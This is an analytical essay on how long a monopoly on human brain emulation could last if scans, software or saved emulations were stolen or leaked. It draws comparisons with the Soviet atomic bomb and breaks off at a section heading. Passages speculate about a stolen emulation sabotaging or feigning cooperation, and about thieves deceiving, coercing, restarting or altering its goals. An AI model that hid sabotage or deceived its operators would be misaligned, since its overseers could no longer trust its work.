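# How long a monopoly on brain emulation could last if scans and software can be stolen or leaked

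## What is a brain emulation, and what would a monopoly on it consist of?

A whole brain emulation is software that models a particular person's brain closely enough to reproduce how that person thinks and acts. People also call the idea "mind uploading". No human emulation exists, and it is doubtful whether anyone has properly emulated even a fly. Claims about a monopoly on emulations are therefore about what would happen if somebody succeeded, and the evidence for them consists of argument, arithmetic and comparison with other technologies.

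The first party to succeed would, for a time, be the only one able to run human minds on computers. In its career profile *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours expects such minds to bring rapid economic growth, but warns that digital people, who neither die nor age, could lock in one set of values for a very long time. A monopolist would have a large say in which values those were. But much of what it owned would be computer files, which an employee could copy and take.

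### From a brain to a program

The standard roadmap is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a workshop in Oxford the year before. It divides the job into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running the model.

To scan a brain, technicians fix it with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop's participants settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until the same structures are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins that mostly don't show up under an electron microscope. Unlike a hospital scan, both methods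 destroy the brain. The resulting brain scan is a record of the brain's structure and, ideally, its chemistry.

Next, programs line up the images, trace each neuron (nerve cell) from slice to slice and mark the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People then correct the programs' errors. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. To turn this into a working model, researchers must also establish how strongly each synapse acts, what makes each neuron fire and how the connections change as the brain learns. For that they need recordings from living brains or a way to infer the answers from the scan.

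In the last step, a computer calculates the state of every neuron from moment to moment, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements. The operators can stop the run and store its state as a saved emulation, which anyone with the right software and hardware can copy and restart.

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, if they had a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change. They concede that builders need some understanding of the brain's function to know which data matter and to test the result. If the hypothesis is right, a thief could also run a stolen emulation without knowing how it works.

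*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it behaves like the original because the same internal causes are at work in it. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might write just like the diarist but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

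How much detail a brain emulation needs is unknown. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics, and most workshop participants guessed that levels four to six would be enough. Those levels range from networks of firing neurons to models that track chemical concentrations inside cells. Emulation relies on the assumption that below some level the details stop mattering to behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that it is infeasible if no such level exists. Seventeen years after their roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question unresolved.

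### What exists in 2026

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Researchers have mapped the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, about ten times. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain about 160,000 neurons, as SciTechDaily reported in *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. In September a second consortium published a map of a male fly's nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe as the largest brain map to date. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues report a map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

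Computers can now simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but researchers lack the maps to wire them correctly. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Schons, who led the 2025 report, describes a simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. It used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. The computing is impressive, but it brings a human emulation hardly any closer, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. A 2025 model of the mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, had nearly ten million neurons and far more biological realism, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and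 It's Wildly Realistic*. Its builders also lacked a complete map of any one mouse's brain, since none exists, so they worked from general databases of cell types and connections.

The fly is the better test because its model uses real wiring. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a simple method to turn a fly connectome into a running model. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they gave every neuron identical properties, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and tuned one overall constant by trial and error. When they fed the model simulated sugar, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Schons adds that they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and that the model could not learn or fly.

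The startup Eon Systems has since claimed the first full emulation of a fly in a virtual body, with more than 125,000 neurons, and plans to emulate a mouse within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's brain model rests on the one by Shiu and colleagues, and the company has not released the new part, which joins the brain to the body. That makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at a different set of virtual flies that spread online in September 2026 and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells.

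Those gaps are much worse for humans. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about one million of a mouse's roughly 70 million. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of mammals to stay extremely hard for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore depend on working out what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry alone, which no one can yet do. Schons would also require an emulation to include hormones and other chemical signals, some non-neuronal cells, and wiring that changes with experience, and he finds no existing model with all of these.

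His optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He allows that the cost could be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, pieced together from data on many brains, without any particular person's memories or personality. These would not meet the definition of an emulation given above, but they could still be valuable if they could learn as people do.

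### What the first project would hold

Suppose all of this works. The project that got there first would have six kinds of asset, and only half of them are files.

| Asset | What it consists of | A file? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning equipment | Microscopes, cutting machines, laboratories for preparing tissue | No |
| Brain scans | Raw images and the wiring traced from them | Yes |
| Emulation software | Programs that turn a scan into a working model and run it | Yes |
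| Saved emulations | Stored states of working emulations, ready to restart | Yes |
| Computing hardware | Processors, memory and the links between them | No |
| Experienced staff | People who know how to make each stage work | No |

Much of the early money goes to equipment. Schons estimates that a first complete mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each further one in the tens of millions, because the project would already have its microscopes. Someone who took a finished scan would not have to pay for the microscopes or the scanning.

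The staff matter because they have tacit knowledge, which is skill that documents and files do not convey. Schons says that brain emulation depends on such knowledge, which people gather over years or decades of hands-on training. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a rival could easily list whom to hire.

The boundary between files and everything else is not always clear. Designs for a microscope are files even though the microscope is not. More important, an emulation of an individual, by Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, keeps most of the original brain's memories and skills. If a project emulated one of its own senior engineers to that standard, the engineer's tacit knowledge would be stored on disk with the project's other files. This would not happen at first if Schons is right that generic emulations come first.

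### Monopoly, lead and decisive strategic advantage

The monopoly is the period in which only one party can run human emulations. If a laboratory starts its first emulation in January 2060 and a rival starts one in January 2062, the monopoly lasts two years, however bad the rival's version is.

The lead is how far the first party is ahead of the next, measured in time, and it can outlast the monopoly. Suppose that by January 2062 a rival also has emulations, but only the first laboratory can run them at ten times human speed, which the rival will not manage until 2065. The monopoly has ended, but the lead is three years. A theft could likewise end a monopoly without shortening the victim's lead much, if the thief ran the stolen minds slowly and did not know how to improve them.

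A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A laboratory that used a two-year monopoly to get rich by renting out emulated accountants would not have one, since its own government could still close it down. It would have one if its emulations had designed weapons that let it disarm every state on earth. People who worry about an emulation monopoly mostly worry that it would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but a monopoly does not guarantee one, however long it lasts. A laboratory might gain such an advantage within months, or fail to gain it in ten years.

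### How a monopoly could end

A monopoly on emulation could end through theft, leakage, reverse engineering or independent development.

Theft means taking scans, software or saved emulations against the holder's will, through hacking, espionage or an insider. Leakage means that they get out without a thief acting for a rival, as when somebody publishes too much, leaves a server open, moves to another employer or releases the files without permission.

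Today's brain mappers release their data on purpose, which gives some idea of what happens once such files are available. A collaboration spent about ten years making the male fly map, then released it under an open licence, so that anyone could have what only a handful of institutions had held. Within days, an independent developer had connected a simulation of it to the video game DOOM, as IlSoftware.it reported in *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. The comparison with human emulation is limited, because a gaming computer can run a fly-sized model, whereas a human one would fill a data centre. Mineault also found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not really link sensing to movement through the fly's own wiring.

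Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions from the product itself or its behaviour. A rival who could only hire the holder's emulations and talk to them would be in the same position as the diary-trained language model. Behaviour carries far less information than the brain that produces it, so the rival would probably end up with an imitation. An imitation might compete for the same customers, but it would not end the monopoly in the sense used here. A rival who obtained a working copy of the emulation software could learn much more.

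Independent development means that a rival reaches the same result through its own research, which no precaution by the holder can prevent. *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (HHMI Janelia, 2025) announced one of the two fly maps in October 2025, and the Harvard and Princeton team published the other eight months later. Both groups worked in an open field, so this is weak evidence about secretive rivals, but it suggests that once the methods are mature, more than one team is likely to be close to finishing.

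Copying, by theft or leakage, is especially worrying because it spares a rival the years and money that independent research takes. Reverse-engineering still takes some of both. The holder may not notice the copying, because they still have the original.

A stolen emulation of a skilled engineer could do engineering work itself, whereas stolen designs are useful only to someone who has engineers to carry them out. From one file the thief could run a thousand copies, all with the same training and none of whom anyone had to recruit, up to the limit of the available hardware (Schons estimates about 20,000 GPUs for even the simplest human-scale model). Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the economic impact of "copyable brains" could be immense, and the same property makes the loss of a single file so damaging. If the stolen emulation were a generic one, the thief would first have to teach it a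 trade, but only once, because the thief could then save and copy the trained version.

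## What could be stolen, and what would a thief still need?

To run an emulation, a thief needs a mind and a program to run it with. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula that separates the two. Write x(t) for the complete state of the simulated brain at one moment, and I for what its senses take in. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),

where f stands for the rules by which neurons and synapses change from one moment to the next. A saved emulation is a copy of x. The emulation software contains f, along with the programs that work out a starting x from a brain scan. Someone who steals only x has an enormous list of numbers, and someone who steals only f has a program with nobody to run.

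### How large are the files?

The raw scan images are by far the largest item. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the images of one human brain, at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). They estimate the world's digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. The best compression they report shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128, which still leaves 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes).

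There may never be a complete set of images to steal. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a project could process each batch of slices as it comes off the microscope, keep the traced wiring and delete the pictures. But early scans will be expensive and hard to repeat, so the project might regret deleting anything. Alternatively, they suggest, it could keep the slices themselves as a library and image them again when necessary. At 50 nanometres thick, the slices from one brain would cover about 28,000 square metres, roughly four football pitches, and a thief would have to physically carry them away.

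The traced wiring is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing a human connectome would take between 1 petabyte (a thousand terabytes) and 100 exabytes, depending on compression. They allow two or three times as much again for backups, which would be as useful to a thief as the original.

The size of a saved emulation depends on how much detail it needs, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it for each of their levels of detail. At level 4, a network of firing neurons, they counted 10¹⁵ connections at eight bytes each, or 8 petabytes. Level 5 adds voltages and ion channels along each neuron's branches, for a total of 10 petabytes. Level 6 adds the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in every small compartment of every cell, for a total of an exabyte.

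More recent figures for the simpler models are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Storing what an emulation needs to keep learning could well double that.

The file might also be far smaller. Theoretical work that Sandberg and Bostrom review suggests that a synapse holds between a quarter of a bit and five bits of information, and a 1990 estimate in their survey puts the whole brain at 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte. That estimate was based on only ten billion neurons, and nobody knows how to fit a working emulation into so little space. The one-terabyte file in the table is therefore an assumption, included to show what would follow if somebody found out how.

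The table also assumes that the emulation software takes up less than a terabyte. This seems safe, because today's neural simulators are ordinary programs and the rules for each type of neuron should not take up much room. The other assumptions are 30-terabyte disks and an outgoing line of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time to send | Disks |
|---|---|---|---|
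| Raw scan | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 51,000–71,000 years | 67–93 million |
| Raw scan, best compression | 16–22 exabytes | 400–560 years | 520,000–730,000 |
| Traced wiring | 1 petabyte–100 exabytes | 9 days–2,500 years | 34–3.3 million |
| Saved emulation, level 6 | 1 exabyte | 25 years | 33,000 |
| Saved emulation, level 5 | 10 petabytes | 93 days | 334 |
| Saved emulation, level 4 | 8 petabytes | 74 days | 267 |
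| Saved emulation, scaled up from the 2025 mouse figures | 1.3–2.6 petabytes | 12–24 days | 44–87 |
| Compact saved emulation (assumed) | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 1 |
| Emulation software (assumed) | under 1 terabyte | under 13 minutes | 1 |

Ninety-three days is a long time to send data out of a building unnoticed, and the holder could make it longer by limiting outgoing traffic. But the line speed is the easiest number here to change, and a link a hundred times faster would carry the same 10 petabytes in 22 hours.

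Copying to disks would be nearly as quick. If each disk writes 250 megabytes a second, 334 of them could be filled in parallel in 33 hours. At 700 grams each, they would weigh about 230 kilograms together and fit in a van. The thief would need access to the machine room and a plausible reason for bringing in that many disks. An insider might have both. None of this would matter for a compact file or the software alone, which could be copied in minutes.

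### What each theft would allow

The times in the last column below are guesses. They assume a capable, well-funded thief who has done some work on emulation already.

| Stolen | What the thief can do at once | What is missing | Time to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scan only | Study the wiring and build crude simulations from it | Emulation software, computers | Years to decades |
| Software only | Study the methods and try them on animal scans | Scanning equipment, a preserved human brain, computers | Two to six years |
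| Saved emulation only | See which quantities the holder tracks in each neuron | The software to run it, computers | Months to several years |
| Software and a saved emulation | Run the person, and make copies | Computers, and the person's cooperation | Days to months |

A thief with only a scan would still need to work out what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, a problem that fly researchers have not yet solved. It is very hard to predict how long this will take. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) drew random dates for each technology that emulation needs, 100,000 times. It used a standard deviation of 10 years for the time needed to build working scanners and 30 years for the neuroscience. A rival whose own software was nearly ready would wait much less, and might have lacked only a good scan.

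Stealing the software would solve the hard problem of how to emulate a brain, but the thief would still have the engineering job of scanning one. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom imagined 1,000 microscopes, each with 1,000 electron beams, imaging a human brain in just under four years. They assumed that only a tenth of the tissue would need imaging at full resolution, and that 1,000 cutting machines, each ten times as fast as the ones they knew, would work for three and a half years. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, and see no fundamental obstacle to moving the image data fast enough to finish a brain in about a year, given enough money. The thief must also find someone willing to leave their brain to the project, preserve it well, and build thousands of microscopes, which are hard to hide.

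In the long run the software might still be more valuable to a thief than a saved emulation. With the software, the thief can keep emulating people they choose, including loyal ones, rather than having only one person who belonged to somebody else's project.

A thief could not run a saved emulation without the software, but the layout of the file would show how many compartments the holder uses for each neuron and which chemicals the model tracks. A rival could try to write a program to match. Part of that program, the general code for stepping a network forward in time, is already available. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) lists five brain simulation platforms that are open to anyone. The secret would be the exact rules for each type of neuron and synapse, especially the rules for learning.

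Two consecutive saved states would help the thief find those rules, because they would show what f had done to x, but they would have to be very close together in time. A detailed simulation might take 10,000 steps for every second of brain time, so two consecutive daily backups would be 864 million steps apart. A thief might learn something from them about slow changes, such as which connections grow, but hardly anything about how a neuron fires.

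A thief with both the software and a saved emulation would still need only a computer and a willing worker. Setting up might still take a while. Sandberg and Bostrom expect designers to fit the computers for emulation to the structure of the brain, and they allow for purpose-built hardware. If the holder's software ran only on the holder's own chips, the thief would have to rewrite it, which could take months. The simulated body and surroundings are less of a problem. Sandberg and Bostrom think the physics and graphics of ordinary computer games could already provide adequate surroundings for a first emulation, though a newly started person might need time to get used to an unfamiliar body.

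### Who could afford to run a stolen emulation?

According to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, emulating a brain at natural speed takes 10¹⁸ calculations a second at level 4, 10²² at level 5 and 10²⁵ at level 6. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the processor that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison, can do about 10¹⁴. An emulation would therefore need about 10,000 of these processors at level 4, 100 million at level 5 and 100 billion at level 6. If emulation really needed as much computing power as the roadmap gives for level 5, neither the holder nor the thief could run one on the computers of 2026.

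The level 5 figure is probably too high. It is based on about 10,000 compartments per neuron, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough for many purposes. They estimate 0.3 to 4 million calculations per second for each neuron, or 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ per second for all 86 billion neurons.

This leaves out the synapses, which account for most of the computation, and the amount depends on how efficiently the program handles them. Suppose a brain has 170 trillion synapses and the program updates each one 10,000 times a second, with eight calculations per update. That takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. But most synapses are inactive most of the time. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, perhaps once a second, and uses 100 calculations each time, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted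 that such methods would save much in a brain with so many connections, because a neuron with 10,000 inputs rarely goes long without receiving a signal.

By this arithmetic, one emulation would need between about 400 and 140,000 processors. The low figure leaves out memory. A Blackwell Ultra has at most 288 gigabytes, so it would take 4,500 to 9,000 of them just to hold the emulation's 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues say the main bottlenecks for large brains are memory and the links between processors, not calculation speed. A fair range is therefore 4,500 to 140,000 processors, which includes Schons's estimate of 20,000.

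Assuming each processor rents for $3 an hour, running the emulation would cost $13,500 an hour (about $120 million a year) at the low figure and $420,000 an hour ($3.7 billion a year) at the high one. A criminal gang could pay for an afternoon at the low rate, but running the emulation long enough to get much work out of it would take a large company or a state. Several technology firms already own enough processors, whereas a gang would have to rent thousands of linked ones without the provider asking what they were for.

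One way round this is to run the person slowly on fewer machines. At 1/120th of natural speed, which the Fudan simulation managed, an eight-hour working day would last 40 days. An engineer run at that speed would do about nine days' work a year, so the copy would technically end the monopoly without threatening anyone.

The other option is to wait, since stolen files remain usable while computers get cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of memory a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every 4.8 years. If the whole cost of running an emulation fell at that rate, $13,500 an hour would become $135 within ten years, which is what a good engineer might charge. At half the rate, it would take about twenty years. A small group that couldn't use the stolen files at first could therefore become a competitor later, if nothing better had replaced the stolen version by then.

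How much the files are worth to a thief also depends on which technology is ready last. In Sandberg's model, computing hardware was last in 56% of the scenarios that led to emulation, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware is last, the first emulation appears when somebody can barely afford a large enough computer. The model gives that project a budget of $1 million to $1 billion. At the upper end, a thief without a billion-dollar computer could not use the files for years. Some rivals might already have their own scans and software and be waiting for the same machines.

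If neuroscience comes last, powerful computers will already be cheap and widespread when the missing knowledge arrives. Sandberg estimated how many emulations a million dollars could run when the technology arrives. When scanning or neuroscience was the bottleneck, the densest half of his results lay below a thousand, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶. He is unsure how seriously to take the most extreme results. With computing that cheap, a small group with a stolen file could run a workforce of emulations. He warns that the results are mostly his own guesses in a different form, and the percentages should carry very little weight, but the contrast with a world where computing power comes last doesn't depend on them.

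Bradley and Saad claim that emulations would need "vastly more computational resources to develop than to deploy". If so, a thief could avoid most of the computation, because the holder has already done it. They give no estimate, but a story in their paper illustrates the claim. In 2080 an imaginary company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is incoherent. She reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, and needs another million or so of trial and error before she can think clearly. Someone who stole the finished Emma would skip all of that and need only enough computing power to run her.

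The numbers are invented, and they apply to an emulation pieced together from many brains. A project that could turn one good scan directly into a working person would need fewer trial runs, so the gap between the costs of developing and running an emulation would be smaller. Some gap would probably remain, because the project would first have to process the images and test its methods on many simulated mice. The gap also helps the company that holds the monopoly. On the day it succeeded, it could use its development computers to run a large number of copies, while a thief with a small cluster ran one.

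### The stolen file is a person

Ordinary stolen software works for whoever runs it, but an emulation might refuse to work. It might also pretend to cooperate while giving wrong answers, or do good work with one carefully hidden flaw. No other stolen technology has had this problem, and because no human emulation exists, we can only reason about what a thief could try.

Sabotage by a stolen emulation is a greater worry for the thief than refusal to work, because the thief can see a refusal. Sabotage is also most dangerous to the thief who has most to gain. A laboratory with good engineers could check the designs made by a stolen emulation of an engineer, but it has less need of another engineer. A group with no engineers would depend on the emulation completely and could not tell whether its designs were sound.

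However, the thief controls everything the emulation sees and hears. The simplest approach is to hide the theft. The thief could build a copy of the holder's virtual office, start the emulation there and assign the day's work. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that surroundings convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, which a handful of modern processors could supply. Imitating the emulation's colleagues would be much harder. An emulation who asked about a colleague's children or a joke from last week's meeting could expose an impostor within minutes.

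If the deception fails, the thief can turn to coercion, using rewards as well as threats. The person can't leave or call anyone, and depends on the thief to stay alive. In Emma's story, her makers use milder forms of control when they confine her, watch her and alter her goals. Bradley and Saad present these as safety measures that a respectable company might adopt, and argue that they are likely to be deeply wrong. A thief could use the same methods with fewer scruples.

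Altering an emulation's goals would be the most complete solution for the thief and probably the hardest. Emulation is attractive because a project might run a brain without understanding it as a whole. A thief who relies on that would not know which of 170 trillion synapses to change to make an emulated engineer loyal, and crude changes could easily damage the judgement that made the engineer worth stealing. Coercion leaves the engineer's skill intact but does not remove their resentment of the thief.

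The thief could also restart the emulation from its saved state, which no kidnapper can do with a captive. The emulation would remember nothing of the previous attempt, so the thief could use what they had learned to try another lie, a better offer or a different threat. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of winning the person over, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. At an hour each and $13,500 an hour, they would cost about $4 million.

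The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the attempts are independent. Three hundred attempts on the same person are not like 300 attempts on different people. Somebody who would die before helping the thief will react in much the same way after every restart. But most people are probably not that resistant to most tasks.

Restarting the emulation erases what the person has learned as well as what they suspect, so it suits short jobs, such as checking a calculation or explaining a document. Designing a new machine might take months of continuous experience, which would give the emulation time to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do about it. The thief could give several copies the same task, keep them apart and compare the results. This would catch careless mistakes but might miss sabotage, since copies of one person may well think of the same trick independently.

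A thief who steals several people can choose among them. If each has a 10% chance of cooperating, there is an 88% chance that at least one in a group of twenty will, and the thief can copy that one as often as the hardware allows. Having a group also solves the problem of checking their work, because one person can review another's. It is uncertain how many people there would be to choose from. Sandberg notes that if scanning is the bottleneck, a few brains may be the templates for many emulations, and an early holder might have only one.

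All this assumes that the emulation is of a particular person with a past and an employer. If the first emulations are generic, as Schons expects, they will have no former colleagues to be loyal to. The thief would have to train such an emulation anyway, and could decide what it learned about its origins.

An unwilling mind seems likely to delay a thief and add to the expense. It might completely stop a thief who holds one stubborn person and wants long, difficult work that nobody else can check. A state with a dozen stolen people and its own engineers would probably get what it wanted.

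### What a rival could learn from behaviour

A rival who steals nothing could still hire the holder's emulations and study what they do but, as with the diary, would learn far too little to reconstruct a brain.

The rival would get far too little information from conversation. If speech carries about 40 bits of information a second, an emulation that talked without a break would produce 1.3 billion bits a year. It would take some 50 million years to convey the 8 petabytes of a level 4 emulation, and over 6,000 years to convey even the hypothetical one-terabyte version. The rival could cut the 6,000 years to six by hiring a thousand copies and asking each about something different, but even that estimate is too generous because it assumes that every word gives new information about the brain. A great many different brains would give the same answer to almost any question. Even recordings from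 inside a living brain are often not enough to determine how a model's neurons should behave, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, and conversation gives much less direct evidence about neurons.

The rival can build an imitation, much as AI developers can train one model on another's answers. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such a model to do well on material similar to what it has learned from and to fail in new situations. That may be good enough for routine work such as preparing tax returns, where customers would not care whether a brain emulation did the work.

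By selling the services of emulated people, the holder would also reveal that emulation works and roughly how much computing it takes, which would help a serious competitor more than anything the emulations said. In 2007 the workshop behind the roadmap could only guess that the right level of detail lay between 4 and 6, and level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4. Outsiders could use the company's prices, building and electricity bill to estimate how much computing each emulated person needed, and rule out the levels that needed more. They would also no longer be risking their money on something that might be impossible.

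### Partial emulations would get out first

Much of what makes a human emulation possible may spread beyond the project before the first emulation succeeds, because the project will have to work in stages. It will first produce accurate models of single neurons, working copies of small pieces of cortex, rules for how synapses change during learning, and tools for mapping wiring from brain images. Each of these has uses outside the project, in medicine, brain research and perhaps AI. People who want them for those purposes will hire the project's staff, read its papers and copy its methods. Some of them will have no interest in emulating people, but what they learn will still be available to somebody who does.

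The roadmap and the 2025 report both support this, though neither is about theft. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers would probably have to emulate parts of a brain successfully to attract the money for a whole one. Their example was a block of visual cortex of about ten cubic millimetres, in which researchers would try to reproduce how a few cells come to respond to lines at a particular angle. Researchers would have to show such results to investors. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to work out how structure determines function in worms, young zebrafish and flies, and then apply the answer to mammals. If their plan succeeds, the most valuable part of f will come from animal research, much of it in universities that routinely publish their results.

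Some of the tools are already public. Researchers estimated in 2023 that it would cost more than $1 billion for people to correct the traced wiring of a single mouse brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a preprint has since described an AI system called PATHFINDER that reportedly speeds up this work 84-fold on good images. That would help a secretive project and all its rivals. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues is also an example of the field's openness, since they published all 24 of its datasets and the code for a calculator that estimates the budget for emulating whichever animal the user selects.

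To do all the difficult work in private, one large project would have to stay sealed for many years while drawing on a tiny pool of specialists, most of whom would have published before they joined and could later leave. Copying brains without learning how they work would not help either, because a method that can copy a whole brain could copy a cubic centimetre of one well before it was ready for the whole.

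The argument has a gap, because partial results can spread for decades without anyone being able to put them together, and one missing piece may be enough to protect a monopoly. For example, a model that gets every neuron's firing right but has the wrong rules for learning might behave like a person for half a minute and then drift. If the holder alone had the right rules, rivals could have everything else and still have no emulation. Sandberg observes that when neuroscience is the last obstacle, the breakthrough can come suddenly, perhaps while everyone else believes that the field has made no progress for years. In that case the holder's secret might be only a few pages of equations, which a departing scientist could memorize and leak without taking any files.

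## How did the United States lose its nuclear monopoly in four years?

The atomic bomb is probably the closest precedent for a stolen monopoly. Spies inside American laboratories passed the design to the Soviet Union, and historians have since read records from both sides. The American monopoly began on 16 July 1945, when the United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico (the Trinity test). It ended about 49 months later, on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a near copy in Kazakhstan.

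### From Trinity to the Soviet test

The Soviet government knew about Western work on the bomb long before the Trinity test. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent home a British report finding that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. For about a year nobody acted on it. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, attributes the delay to the German advance on Moscow and to the suspicion of Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, that the report was a trap (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people to work on it.

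Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 over 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov's team started an experimental reactor in December 1946. The first bomb test came in 1949, two years later than he had first promised.

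The United States learned of the Soviet test from its fallout. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, an air force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska on 3 September carrying filters for radioactive debris, and technicians found traces on them. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. After more flights and laboratory work, American and British scientists concluded that the debris came from a plutonium bomb that had exploded in the last days of August. On 23 September President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had taken place in the Soviet Union in recent weeks but gave no details. The announcement surprised Soviet leaders, who had hoped to keep the test secret. They would have had a better chance of doing so before that spring, when the detection network began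 operating routinely.

Unlike a nuclear test, a rival's first emulation would not scatter detectable radioactive debris. The monopoly holder might notice a large new data centre, but many data centres have other uses, so it could easily fail to realise that its monopoly had ended.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

Most American forecasts dated the Soviet bomb too late, often by years. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects many of them, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's.

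| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | In six years | About two years late |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | In perhaps two years | Almost two years early |
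| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In five years | About two years late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Four months to four years late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 | At least two years late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly four years late |

Steury observes that the CIA's forecasts became more precise but less accurate as its analysts did more work. The analysts repeated their mid-1953 estimate for the first Soviet bomb five days before the Soviet test and, according to Burr, again on 20 September, three weeks after it.

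The analysts' biggest mistake was about uranium. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and they kept the surveys' figures even after noting that good evidence from 1947 contradicted them. A source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany had reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium east every month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month.

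Gordin points out that people with more access to American secrets tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew how much construction the bomb had taken and that an American-British trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He expected industry and raw materials to slow the Soviets down, and they did. But he underestimated what Stalin could force a ruined economy to do, and he seems to have ignored Soviet espionage, although he knew more about it than any other forecaster. The managers of an emulation project could easily make the same mistake, because they would remember their failed scans and might assume that a rival had to fail just as often.

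### What the Soviets learned, and how

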